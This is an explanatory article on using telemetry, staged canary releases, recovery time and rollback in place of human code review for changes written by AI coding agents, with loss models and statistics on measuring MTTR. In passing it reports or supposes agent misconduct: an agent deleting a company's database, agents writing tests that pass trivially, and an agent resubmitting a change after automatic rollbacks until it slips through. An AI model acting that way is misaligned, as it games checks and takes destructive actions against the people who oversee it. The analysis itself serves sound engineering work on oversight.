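# Telemetry, Recovery Time and Rollback as Safety Mechanisms for Software Changes Made Without Human Review

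## Code review, deployment and recovery: the basic concepts

In code review, someone other than the author reads a software change before it takes effect. Most software companies have long treated this as their main check on quality. AI coding agents are programs, built on large language models, that can edit files, run tests and submit the result on their own. They now write changes faster than people can read them, and some organisations have begun to release some of these changes without human review. These organisations rely instead on measuring the running system, releasing each new version to a few users first, and undoing bad changes quickly.

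An unreviewed change is a change to code, configuration or data that reaches production, the live system that users depend on, without a person having read it. A change that only an AI system has read still counts as unreviewed.

### From edit to users

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to speed up its checkout page. The agent rewrites the function that calculates delivery charges and opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits submitted for checking before it joins the shared codebase. (Meta calls this a diff.) Automated tests then run the function on known addresses and compare the charges it returns with the correct ones. A colleague reads the edits, asks about anything odd and approves them. Merging the pull request adds the edits to the shared codebase, but customers don't use the new code until deployment, when the shop builds a runnable version from the codebase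 and installs it on its servers.

A careful team starts with a canary release, sending the new version to a small share of servers or users and comparing it with the old version before installing it everywhere. The comparison depends on telemetry, the measurements that a running system emits about itself, such as error rates, response times, logs and traces (records of each request's route through the system). If the canary covers 2% of customers, a fault that the team catches at this stage should reach about 2% of them. A fault's blast radius is the share of users, data or systems it can affect before someone stops it. This share can differ greatly between users and data. For example, a canary that serves 2% of customers but writes to a database shared by all of them can damage records belonging to the other 98%.

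*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) lists peer review, automated testing, canary releases and gradual deployment as the usual steps at large companies. Engineers then watch logs and other telemetry so that they can roll back fast. Monitoring and rollback have therefore supplemented human review for years. The newer proposal is to remove the human reviewer for some or all changes and rely on the later steps instead.

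### Undoing a change, and how long it takes

Suppose the agent's new function crashes on addresses that have no postcode. The shop could respond in several ways. A rollback returns the running system to an earlier known-good version or state, here yesterday's version of the checkout. A revert is a new change to the codebase that cancels the earlier one. It takes effect only once deployed, so it has to go through the steps described above like any other change. Teams often do both, because a rollback alone leaves the faulty function in the codebase, and the next deployment would release it again. The shop could also fix forward, which means repairing the fault with a further change instead of going back. If the agent had put the new function behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of behaviour on or off without deploying new code, an engineer could turn the function off.

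Recovery involves more than the undoing. The clock might run like this:

| Stage | What happens | Time | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | Crashes begin on the canary servers; an alert fires | 10:00–10:12 | 12 |
| Diagnosing | An engineer connects the crashes with the morning's release | 10:12–10:20 | 8 |
| Repairing | The engineer rolls back to yesterday's version | 10:20–10:23 | 3 |
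| Confirming | Failed checkouts return to their normal level and stay there | 10:23–10:30 | 7 |

Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the average time from the start of a failure to restored service, including the time taken to notice the failure. The shop's total is 30 minutes, of which the rollback took three. A team that started its clock at the alert would report 18 minutes for the same event. A failure that nobody has noticed is not included in the average, so MTTR can be low while any number of faults are still running.

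Rolling back also requires less diagnosis than fixing forward. The engineer only needs to know which release caused the problem. To fix forward, they need to know why the function crashes, which is presumably harder when nobody on the team has ever read its code.

A companion measure, the change failure rate, is the share of deployments that cause a failure needing urgent repair. At a rate of 5%, a team that deploys 200 times a month has to make 10 urgent repairs. If agents raise the number of deployments to 1,200 and the rate stays the same, the team has to make 60.

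### What human review is for

Formal code review began in 1976 with Michael Fagan's inspections at IBM, where groups read code line by line in long meetings to reduce defects. Modern review is lighter, with colleagues leaving comments in a software tool when they have time. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. Of the 873 programmers who answered their survey, 44% named finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. Yet only 14% of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted by hand concerned defects. Most of these pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five comments concerned security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code made up 29% of the 570 comments. The next largest category was reviewers' attempts to understand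 what the change was for.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) uses this record to argue strongly against compulsory human review. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents can now serve every established goal of review more cheaply, and that a person reading AI-written code gives little real assurance because the code looks right, the tests pass, and close scrutiny takes more effort than the reviewer can spare. The paper relies on existing studies and reports no new experiment. Comment counts are also a weak guide to what review prevents. One remark about a security hole can be worth more than fifty about variable names, and Adams and colleagues mention that authors take more care when they know a peer will look, an effect that comment counts don't capture.

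Finding defects is only one purpose of code review. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees also used it to learn unfamiliar parts of the system, keep the team aware of where the code was going, and ensure that more than one person understood each area. Managers wanted to prevent anyone from "secretly" making changes. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) adds that review records the reasons for a change. Review also involves responsibility for the change, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that approval and later audit both assume an author who stays available for questions, whereas an agent's session ends and there is no colleague left to ask.

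Telemetry and rollback could take over some of the defect-finding from code review. They suit the missing postcode bug because a crash is easy to count and the old version is still available. If the new function instead undercharged rural customers by a few per cent, checkouts would still succeed, the page would be faster, and the error rate would not change. A security hole produces no signal until somebody exploits it, and no measurement in production detects unreadable code.

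Telemetry and rollback are even less able to replace the knowledge sharing that happens in code review, and losing it may slow recovery. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a causal theory from blog posts and forum threads by software practitioners. In this theory, shallow reading leaves a team unable to understand its own code, which then becomes harder to debug and has no real owner. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and the paper presents it as propositions for others to test. Monperrus answers that agents can write explanations on demand when a change merges. Perhaps they can, but that would take a separate tool, because error-rate graphs and rollbacks don't teach anyone how the checkout works.

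Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, argues for rollback over review but concedes a gap in responsibility. Agents currently act under the account of the person running them, so the audit log records that person, and a fast rollback ends the incident without showing which agent caused it. Monperrus would keep a named human approver for high-risk changes and regulated code.

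### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

The phrase "AI writing the code" covers practices with very different risks. *Agentic process evidence* cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of new code at the company and that engineers approve it. If engineers read the code before approving it, all of it is reviewed. However, some of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample describe skimming.

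Elsewhere, only an AI reviewer reads the code. Meta allows certain low-risk changes written by an agent to enter the codebase after a series of automated checks, without requiring a person to see them. In one of these checks, a language model reads the edits for bugs and security problems. One worry is that the author and reviewer share blind spots. Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the kind of flaw its own family tends to produce, and proposes using several independent reviewing agents, potentially built on different models, to address missed defects in general. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) examines a project whose operator delegated both writing and reviewing to agents because reading all the source code was unrealistic. The checks that replaced reading developed by trial and error, as failures exposed weaknesses.

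Code can also be accepted on the basis of tests alone. After a visit, Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that a three-person team at the software company StrongDM works under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". This approach depends on the quality of the tests, and an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the tests pass trivially. The team therefore writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do, often stored outside the codebase so that the coding agents cannot see them. It judges the software by how often the software would probably satisfy a user across many trial runs.

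An agent that acts directly on production may bypass the whole review and deployment path. When it changes a setting, runs a database command or flips a feature flag on the live system, there may be no pull request to review. Rousseau describes a similar case at Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software. An agent moving Rootly's feature flags from an old system to a new one flipped the wrong flag in the wrong system. The code it had written was correct and passed the tests, but the mistake broke a feature for hours in staging, a rehearsal copy of production. Rollback works least well for direct changes to production because it needs an earlier version or state to return to, and an action on live data may leave none.

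### Why the question became pressing

More than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, began with an agent's draft. There were 110 million of these, about six times as many as in March, when the share was 17%, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The true share is probably higher, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). These figures do not measure how much of the code is AI-written or whether a person read it.

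The evidence on that last point is mixed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites repository studies in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review. Agarwal and colleagues tracked public GitHub projects and found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over half in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. But they also report that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who started the agent, against 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether independent review of agents' work is above or below the human rate depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. Public projects therefore do not show a simple decline in review. The volume of changes does show that demand on reviewers is growing, and the strain is visible inside companies. At Meta, changes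 per developer rose by half in a year while the share reviewed within a day fell.

### The case for fast recovery, and the doubt about it

People who favour relying on recovery start from that arithmetic. Rousseau argues that reading every change thoroughly is no longer possible, and that most faults that hurt customers look fine in review because the code is correct but the agent did not understand the situation in which it would run. On this view, engineering time is better spent on realistic tests, gradual releases, alarms tied to what customers experience, and automatic rollback. If the shop detects its postcode crash within minutes and rolls back the change when it has reached only 2% of customers, the crash costs very little, and paying someone to prevent it by reading the code may cost more. The argument depends on the organisation detecting and reversing errors quickly.

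Rousseau has a product to sell in this area, but is frank about the evidence: "I won't claim it works yet." The supporting example is Intercom, a software company where agents drive 93% of pull requests and 19% go through with no human reviewer. Downtime from breaking changes there fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled. This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison at one company during a period when much else changed, and Intercom itself describes what it built as AI review. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better checks before merging and how much from quicker recovery afterwards.

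The claim assumes that errors can be seen and reversed, and both conditions are open to doubt. Some errors stay hidden for too long. The undercharged deliveries could continue for weeks before an accountant noticed, and a latent fault, a defect that is live but harmless until some later condition triggers it, can pass through every stage of a canary release undetected. Other errors are visible at once but cannot be undone. If a new version of the checkout exposed a customer list to strangers, restoring the previous version would not make the list private again. Rousseau's own cases fit the argument awkwardly. The misplaced flag at Rootly went unnoticed for hours, and the article's list of recent agent failures includes PocketOS, a company that lost its database to a coding agent in nine seconds.

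## Theory: what fast recovery can and cannot limit

### The availability formula

The argument for fast recovery starts from a formula that computer engineers have used since at least the 1980s. Availability, A, is the fraction of time for which a system is up and able to do its job:

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF, or mean time to failure, is the average time a system runs before it fails. If the online shop's checkout fails once every 500 hours, roughly every three weeks, and takes half an hour to recover, its availability is 500/500.5, or 99.9%. The shop could reach 99.99% by making failures ten times rarer or by recovering in three minutes. When failures are rare, the fraction of time lost is close to MTTR/MTTF. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) concludes from this that a tenfold cut in recovery time improves availability as much as a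 tenfold increase in time to failure.

If agents multiply the shop's changes by twelve, and each change is as likely to fail as before, failures come about every 42 hours. By the same formula, the shop then has to recover in two and a half minutes to stay at 99.9%.

Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC), a joint project of Stanford and Berkeley that began in 2001, built a research programme on this arithmetic. *Recovery Oriented Computing* (Patterson, Brown and colleagues, 2002) proposed treating hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with, because decades of prevention had not got rid of them. Fox's *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002) gives several reasons for working to reduce MTTR. Operators cause over half of outages, and better hardware doesn't stop people making mistakes. Recovery time is also easier to check than time to failure. Hardly any customer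 could verify the 120-year MTTF that disk makers quoted, but anyone can time a recovery that takes hours.

Fox's third reason concerns users. In April 2002 eBay had a 280-minute outage that affected most of its services and made the news. One six-minute outage a week would have given about the same availability over a year, but probably nobody would have written about the short outages.

The project's main tool was the restart. Candea and colleagues cite an estimate that application failures and hardware faults cause 60% of unplanned downtime in businesses, and that 80% of these are transient, meaning that a reboot clears them. Restarting only the failed part of a satellite ground station cut its recovery time by a factor of three to four. A bad code change is not transient, so the postcode bug comes back after every reboot. But rollback, like a restart, returns the system to a state that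 people already understand and have tested. The ROC researchers deliberately focused on internet services, where each request is short and a failure loses little work, and they did not advise anyone to spend less on debugging.

John Allspaw, who had worked on operations at Flickr and Etsy, brought the argument to web companies. In *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)*, Allspaw (2010) argues that recovering quickly matters more than failing rarely (MTBF is mean time between failures, and F is failure). He compares a Jeep, built so that its owner can reach every bolt, with a Rolls-Royce, which seldom breaks down but then spends a long time with the manufacturer. He cites feature flags and gradual rollouts as signs that the industry had already chosen quick recovery. He limits the claim to "most types" of failure because some, such as accidental data loss, should never happen.

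Gray (1985) distinguished availability, which is doing the right thing within the required time, from reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing. A checkout that undercharges rural customers all month, or shows one customer another's address, is up the whole time, so its availability figure does not reflect either failure.

### A model of expected loss

A slightly larger formula can take in both kinds of failure. The expected loss per day is

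L = N × p × [(1 − q) × c × s × R + q × D]

where

- N is the number of changes per day, and p is the probability that a change causes a failure;
- q is the share of those failures whose damage nobody can undo;
- c is the cost per hour of a failure that hits everyone, s is the share of users exposed, and R is the recovery time in hours;
- D is the average permanent loss when the damage can't be undone.

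The first half of the bracket is ordinary engineering practice. Brown's *Know thy enemy* describes how a Google team ranks risks for its cloud customers. The team adds the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplies the sum by the number of failures expected per year and the percentage of users affected. The result is measured in bad minutes per year.

The second half is missing from Google's version, and an example in conference slides by Brown (2018) shows what difference that makes. An operator deletes the database by accident once in four years. Detection takes 5 minutes and restoring a backup takes 480, which comes to 121 bad minutes a year. The same slides list a bug that breaks an uncommon type of request for 2% of users every 90 days and goes unnoticed for a day. By the same formula, that costs about 119 minutes. The two risks look equal, although whatever customers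 entered after the last backup may be gone for good in the first case. (In the second case detection takes 24 hours and repair takes half an hour, so even an instant rollback would save almost nothing.)

Some invented numbers show how the full formula behaves. Let p be 0.1%, let a complete outage cost $10,000 an hour, and let each failure reach 5% of users. Let one failure in a hundred do permanent damage, at an average of $50,000. The expected daily loss is then:

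| Recovery time | 2,500 changes a day | 30,000 changes a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | $2,490 | $29,850 |
| Five minutes | $1,350 | $16,240 |
| Zero | $1,250 | $15,000 |

Cutting recovery from an hour to five minutes saves over $1,100 a day at the lower volume. Making it instant saves only another $100. As R approaches zero, the remaining cost is N × p × q × D, which grows in proportion to the number of changes.

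Suppose a company goes from 2,500 changes a day to 30,000 while cutting its recovery time from an hour to five minutes. Its loss from recoverable failures stays the same, but its total loss rises from $2,490 to $16,240 a day because it has twelve times as many permanent losses.

The daily average is a poor guide to very large losses because it spreads them over the good years, which doesn't help a company that has already gone bankrupt. Suppose one failure in 10,000 would ruin the company. It can expect that failure about once in eleven years at the lower volume and about once in eleven months at the higher volume.

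The model understates the benefit of fast recovery in at least one way, because it treats D as fixed even though some permanent damage builds up while the fault is live. A page that leaks customer records leaks more of them in a day than in five minutes, and more from all users than from 2% of them. A better version would split D into damage that grows with time and exposure and damage that is complete at once. Quick rollback and small canaries limit only the first part. The second includes losses as quick as PocketOS's.

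The model can also be used to estimate how much human review is worth. With the numbers above and one-hour recovery, a failure costs about $995 on average, so a reviewer who caught every fault would save the company about one dollar per change, which is less than it costs to have an engineer read the change. If the average permanent loss is $50 million instead of $50,000, the same reviewer saves about $500 per change. Much of the disagreement over whether to keep review probably comes from different beliefs about q and D in people's own systems. The natural compromise is to review only the changes that could do irreversible harm, but somebody, or some program, must recognise those changes beforehand, and a harmless-looking change to a shared setting may be one of them.

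### When recoveries overlap

This section has so far treated each failure separately. We can check whether that is realistic with Little's law, a result from queueing theory. For incidents, the law means that the average number open at once equals the rate at which they occur multiplied by the average time each stays open. The table applies it to two volumes of change that companies have reported, with one-hour recovery and an assumed failure rate of 0.1%.

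| | 2,500 changes a day | 30,000 changes a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New incidents per day | 2.5 | 30 |
| Incidents open, on average | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Time with at least one open | 10% | 71% |
| Time with two or more open | 0.5% | 36% |
| Further changes landing during each recovery | 104 | 1,250 |

The two rows of percentages assume that incidents start independently of one another, and all the figures assume that changes arrive evenly around the clock. If most changes land in office hours, the figures for those hours will be worse than the ones in the table.

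At the lower volume, an engineer who gets an alert can usually assume that there is one fault and that a recent change caused it. If the alert fires 20 minutes after the bad change goes live, about 35 changes have landed since then. Testing the middle version, and then repeatedly halving the range that remains, finds the bad change in about six tests. At the higher volume there are about 417 changes to search, but nine tests are enough. The main difficulty at that volume is overlapping incidents. Halving works when there is one fault, so that versions before the bad change pass and later ones fail. When two or more incidents are open, as they are a third of the time, the error graphs mix their symptoms, and a test can fail because of the other fault.

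Undoing the change gets harder too. Rolling the whole system back to the version before the bad change removes everything that landed after it, which can mean 1,250 other changes, some of them repairs for other incidents. And if at least one incident is open 71% of the time, a version from an hour ago or from yesterday more likely than not has some other fault.

The alternative is to revert only the faulty change. This works as long as no later change builds on it. Suppose one in 2,000 later changes edits the same lines. With 104 later changes, the chance of a collision is about 5%, and with 1,250 it is about 46%. Some dependencies don't show up as collisions. If a later change to the order-confirmation email calls the new delivery function, reverting that function causes no collision but breaks the email.

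These difficulties in turn lengthen recovery. If they increase the average recovery time from one hour to two, Little's law gives an average of 2.5 open incidents, and 2,500 more changes land during each one.

A large organisation can avoid this problem in two ways. If it spreads its 30,000 daily changes over 300 separately deployed services, each service gets 100 changes a day, and about four land during an hour's recovery. That is fewer than in a single system with 2,500 changes a day, but it holds only if the services don't share components such as a database. Recovering in five minutes also brings the average number of open incidents back to 0.10. A company that makes twelve times as many changes therefore needs recovery that is about twelve times faster, or a system divided into more independent parts, to find and undo faults as easily as before.

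### Whether MTTR can show improvement

The loss model and Little's law use the average recovery time, so a company that relies on recovery needs to know its average and whether it is improving, but both are surprisingly hard to determine.

Most incidents are short, but a few are extremely long. At one company in a Google study, the median incident lasted 67 minutes, but one in twenty lasted more than 528 minutes. The few long incidents determine the mean, and which quarter they fall in is largely luck.

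That study is *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Davidovič, 2021), published by Google. SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running. Davidovič tested MTTR by simulation, using real incident durations from three unnamed companies. He drew two random groups of incidents, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, as a product that always worked might do, and compared the two means. He repeated this many times and counted how often the improvement showed. *Measuring Incident Duration* (Benninghoff, 2025) puts the samples at roughly 50 to 300 incidents. The incident counts below come from Nash's slides, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022), and the results come from a passage quoted in *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024).

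| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Runs in which MTTR got worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Runs showing a gain of 15 minutes or more | 49% | 50% | 64% |

A manager at Company B who bought this perfect product would have had a 40% chance of seeing MTTR rise. Benninghoff fitted a log-normal distribution, a standard skewed curve, to Company B's incident durations. Its mean is about 148 minutes, so a 10% cut saves about 15 minutes. With about 50 incidents in each group, chance alone moves the difference between the two means by about 56 minutes either way, nearly four times the real improvement.

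Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile did little better. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives long incidents less weight, detected the change, but only with 500 or more incidents. Davidovič allows exceptions for very large datasets, such as the hard-disk failures that the storage company Backblaze records, and for very large improvements of around 80%.

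The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public incident reports ranging from status pages to full investigations, let others repeat the test. The first VOID report, in 2021, drew on about 1,800 incident reports. According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, it found that outside users saw 53% of incidents resolved within two hours and that durations had the same long tail. By the second report, in 2022, the database held nearly 10,000 incidents from just under 600 companies, according to Verica, which ran it. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, describes repeating Davidovič's experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the runs, MTTR got longer even though the simulated incidents had got shorter.

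Nash also looked for a link between how long an incident lasted and how severe the company had rated it, and found almost none, with only a tiny effect at two companies. One of the longest entries, at 116 hours, was for a log update at the video company Wistia. This result deserves some caution because the severities and times come mostly from companies' own status pages, and Nash acknowledges that start and end times are a matter of judgement. It still fits the loss model, in which duration is one of several factors and does not affect the part of a permanent loss that happens immediately.

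Allspaw had reached a similar view before either study. In a note added to the 2010 essay in October 2017, he still ranked recovery over prevention but wrote that taking the mean "makes absolutely no sense, whatsoever", since incidents aren't comparable and the start time of an event is "infinitely negotiable". Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) goes further, using a method from manufacturing that separates stable processes from those whose past behaviour can't be used to predict their future. It argues that a sample mean can't characterise incidents because they are by definition moments when a system has gone out of control. If that is right, collecting data on more incidents won't make the mean more informative.

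It is probably too strong for some purposes. Total downtime equals the number of incidents multiplied by their mean duration, however the durations are distributed, so the mean describes a past year's downtime well, though it is a poor guide to whether next year will be better. Some failures also resemble each other. If a company has 30 bad deployments a day, most of them caught on a canary and rolled back by the same program, its failures are more like those of Backblaze's disks than like a collection of unique disasters.

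Benninghoff's 2025 simulation shows how much data that would take. It used the geometric mean and required a statistically significant result. With 100 incidents before a 10% improvement in recovery time and 100 after, it detected the improvement 9% of the time. Reliable detection took 4,000 incidents on each side, which is eighty years of data in total at 100 incidents a year. When recovery time was halved, 100 incidents on each side were enough to detect the change 97% of the time. A single company can therefore detect a large change in recovery time but not a modest one. Benninghoff thinks this is also why DORA, a research programme that surveys thousands of people in software teams, can find patterns in recovery times that no single company could.

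Even a well-measured mean recovery time understates what customers go through. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains this with the inspection paradox, in which more people encounter a long outage than a short one. Take nine outages of ten minutes and one of ten hours. The mean is 69 minutes, but if customers arrive at a steady rate, 87% of those who meet an outage meet the long one. In Brooker's example, the median recovery takes 30 minutes and one in a hundred takes ten hours or more. The company's MTTR is just over an hour, but the outages its customers encounter last around six hours on average. Customers arrive partway through these outages, so their average remaining wait is about three hours, given by Brooker's formula E[X²]/2E[X], where X is the outage's duration and E denotes an average. Brooker concludes that engineers should study the longest recoveries rather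 than trim them from the data as outliers.

Despite this, MTTR is still in use. On a podcast Google (2026) recorded at the SREcon Americas conference, two reliability specialists complained that a keynote had just brought it back.

Davidovič offers better measurements than MTTR, but only for some contexts. The VOID reports recommend service level objectives (SLOs), which are targets for what users should get, such as 99.9% of checkouts succeeding within two seconds. An SLO measures harm to users directly, and nobody has to decide when an incident began. According to CSO, the 2022 report concedes that SLOs are also backward-looking and don't account for known risks. Nash therefore adds measures of how an organisation copes: how many people and teams an incident pulled in, how many incidents ran at the same time, and how many people read the write-up afterwards. In a later talk, *Comparing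 Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash recommends collecting these counts as part of a closer analysis of incidents, because MTTR alone can't show why a system failed. Counting simultaneous incidents would at least show a company the overlap that Little's law predicts.

Permanent losses are even harder to track because they are rare. Benninghoff's 2024 simulation modeled a large firm that suffers a data breach about once every three years, then added a control that prevents a quarter of breaches. The firm had fewer breaches in the five years after the change than in the five years before in 48% of runs, and more in 29%. It would have needed 250 years of data on each side to be reasonably sure of the control's effect. A company that stops reviewing changes and has no disaster in the following year has learned very little about q.

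This is the best argument for Nash's other recommendation, to study near misses, the faults that somebody caught before they did harm. They are more common than disasters, although it is difficult to decide what counts as a near miss. CSO repeats a puzzle from the 2022 report in which a company's backups fail for a month and neither the team nor the customers notice. There is no outage, and MTTR does not change. But a database deleted during that month would have been lost permanently, while Google's formula would have counted the deletion as eight hours of downtime.

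## Engineering practice: detecting a bad change during a staged release

A staged release can reduce two quantities in the loss formula above: the share of users who meet a fault and the time before anyone notices it. The new version goes to one machine, then to a small region, then to larger groups of regions. At every stage, a program checks the new version's measurements and halts the release if they look bad.

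### From one machine to every region

Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing company AWS, described how its teams do this in a 2020 essay, *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, which AWS (2021) later submitted to the US standards agency NIST. Amazon's regions are groups of data centres in different parts of the world, and each region contains several Availability Zones, which Amazon keeps separate so that one can fail without the others. A new version first has to pass tests in rehearsal environments, the last of which has the same alarms as production. It then goes through these stages in a typical pipeline:

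| Stage | Where the new version runs | Minimum wait afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One machine | A single server, with at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone | 1 hour |
| First wave | One quiet region, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Second wave | One busy region, one zone at a time | 2–4 hours |
| Third wave | Three regions | 2–4 hours |
| Fourth wave | Up to 12 regions | 2–4 hours |
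| Fifth wave | All remaining regions | 2–4 hours |

Each wave starts with a single machine. The first region is quiet so that a bad change affects few customers, and the second is busy so that customers are likely to use every part of the new code. The waits, known as bake time, are longest early on, when the team knows least about the change. A wait can also require a minimum number of requests, because a quiet service might go an hour without running the new code. There are further waits between zones, and deployments can't start at night or at weekends, so a change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

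A release usually proceeds with nobody watching, while the pipeline monitors an alarm that fires when errors, response times, processor load, memory use or several other measurements cross a limit. The single machine has its own alarms because its faults barely change the regional average. If it handles 2% of requests and fails a tenth of them, the region's error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. When an alarm fires, the pipeline restores the previous version, often before the engineer on call has started working on the problem. An active alarm also stops any new deployment from starting. Configuration changes and feature flags go through similar pipelines, which matters because elsewhere these changes most easily bypass code review.

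The payments company Stripe releases changes in smaller steps. Its annual letter for 2023 (Stripe, 2024) describes a release that starts on one machine and advances to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic, with pauses in between. If the system finds an anomaly in any of 55,000 metrics, it withdraws the machines that run the new code. Stripe released one core service this way about 400 times a day. On 8 February 2024, a faulty change still reached 1% of Stripe's most critical traffic and caused payments to fail for six minutes. The three worst-affected businesses lost 39, 15 and 12 payments. This was Stripe's biggest incident of 2024 up to mid-March, when the letter came out.

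Both companies release changes at a very high rate. AWS's *Amazon Builders' Library FAQs* report over 150 million deployments a year, or nearly five a second. AWS's *Implement change*, a guide for customers, still lists not deploying to several zones of a region at once among the company's most important rules. In 2026, Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* reported that the company had merged well over 1,000 pull requests a day in the previous year, while its critical services were available 99.9996% of the time, which is equivalent to about two minutes of downtime a year.

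None of this is evidence about unreviewed changes, though, because Amazon's pipeline blocks any change that a member of the service's team has not approved. The reviewer also checks things that the later stages depend on, and a sample checklist in Liguori's essay includes whether existing monitoring covers the change and whether the team could roll it back without problems. A company that copied the pipeline without the reviewer would lose these checks and send more faults into the canary. If review caught half of all faults and the staged release caught 95% of the rest, dropping review would double the number that reach all customers, even if the staged release worked as well as before.

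### How much traffic a canary needs

Suppose one order in a thousand at the online shop comes from an address with no postcode, and that the checkout already fails 0.1% of the time for other reasons. The agent's bug then raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A standard approximation gives the number of requests, n, that each version must handle before a test can reliably tell the two rates apart:

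n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the average of the two failure rates and δ is the difference between them. The 16 comes from choosing a test that catches a real difference 80% of the time (its power) and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy releases (its level). For the postcode bug, p is 0.0015 and δ is 0.001, so n is about 24,000. If the canary receives 10 requests a second, it reaches that number in 40 minutes.

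| Failure rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests per version | Time at 10 requests a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,100 | 2 minutes |
| 0.2% | 24,000 | 40 minutes |
| 0.15% | 80,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.11% | 1.7 million | 47 hours |

Monitoring detects a badly broken checkout almost at once, but a release that makes the checkout only slightly worse can pass through a normal bake time undetected. The harm in the meantime may be small. The postcode bug, for example, causes about 24 more failed checkouts than usual during those 40 minutes.

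If a canary with 2% of customers gets 10 requests a second, the whole shop gets 500, which makes it very large. A shop with a hundredth of that traffic would need almost three days to find the same bug. Sending half its customers to the new version would cut that to under three hours, but would expose many more of them to the bug. Small companies have to choose between limiting exposure and detecting bugs quickly, while Amazon and Stripe mostly don't, so big companies' results are a poor guide for small teams.

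The minimum request counts in Amazon's pipeline make it likely that the new code has run. Liguori's example is to wait for at least 100 requests to one function. That is far too few to measure how often the code fails, because a fault that breaks 1% of requests has a 37% chance of causing no failures in the first 100.

The test also needs something to compare the canary with. Slack's *The Scary Thing About Automating Deploys* argues that having a comparison makes a release easier to judge than a system's general health. If the old and new versions each produce 100 errors a second, the new one has probably broken nothing, even if that rate is too high. Uber describes its staged rollouts as experiments, with a treatment group that has the new feature and a control group that doesn't. The two groups should otherwise be as similar as possible. A freshly started server is often slow until it has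 filled its caches, so the canary should be compared with servers that have also just restarted but run the old version. The formula also assumes that requests fail independently. If one customer presses "pay" ten times and it fails each time, the test counts ten independent failures when they probably share a cause, and false alarms become more common than the formula predicts.

### Many metrics and many false alarms

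Netflix automated these comparisons because it had more than 700 services, too many for people to watch, and because engineers judged graphs by eye, which made their judgements "squishy", or hard to repeat and evaluate (Netflix, 2015). In 2018 Netflix and Google released Kayenta, an open-source program based on Netflix's internal tool. It works with the deployment tool Spinnaker and takes data from several monitoring systems (*Google Taps Netflix for Open Source Canary Analysis*). The user chooses metrics, such as error rates and memory use, and Kayenta compares them statistically and gives the canary a single overall score (SiliconANGLE, 2018).

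A combined score helps reduce the false alarms that come from testing many metrics separately. Suppose a pipeline tests 50 independent metrics and halts if any of them looks worse at the 1% level. A healthy release passes all 50 tests with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so the pipeline halts about 40% of healthy releases. If 20 releases in every 1,000 are bad and the tests catch 16 of them, the pipeline will also roll back about 390 good ones, so only about one rollback in 25 will be justified.

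One remedy is to test each metric at 0.02% instead of 1%. This lowers the false-alarm rate for the whole release to 1%, but detecting the postcode bug then takes about 62,000 requests, or an hour and three quarters. Another remedy is to score the release, for example by the percentage of metrics that pass, and halt the pipeline only if the score falls below 95%. At least three of the 50 metrics then have to fail, which happens in only 1.4% of healthy releases. But a fault that affects a single metric leaves the score at 98%, so the release continues even if that metric is completed payments. A team can set the pipeline to halt whenever a critical metric fails, but it first has to identify which metrics are critical.

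Real metrics are correlated. When a server slows down, its response times, queue lengths and timeouts all increase, so the true false-alarm rate is lower than this arithmetic gives. But a system with 55,000 metrics, as at Stripe, still needs a very low false-alarm rate for each one. If the metrics were independent, each would have to trip by chance less than once in a million releases to keep false rollbacks below about one release in twenty.

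Besides delaying releases, frequent false rollbacks lead people to assume that the next one is false too and retry the release. An agent told to get its change into production might do the same. If the test catches a bad change 80% of the time and the agent resubmits the change after each rollback, the change has about an even chance of getting through within three attempts. Slack's *Deploy Safety* describes how the company built trust in its alarms before automating rollback. It spent a quarter on automatic monitoring, then another in which alerts fired but people did the rolling back, to confirm that the alerts matched real harm to customers. Slack then automated rollback, and many of the automatic rollbacks kept the effect on customers below ten minutes.

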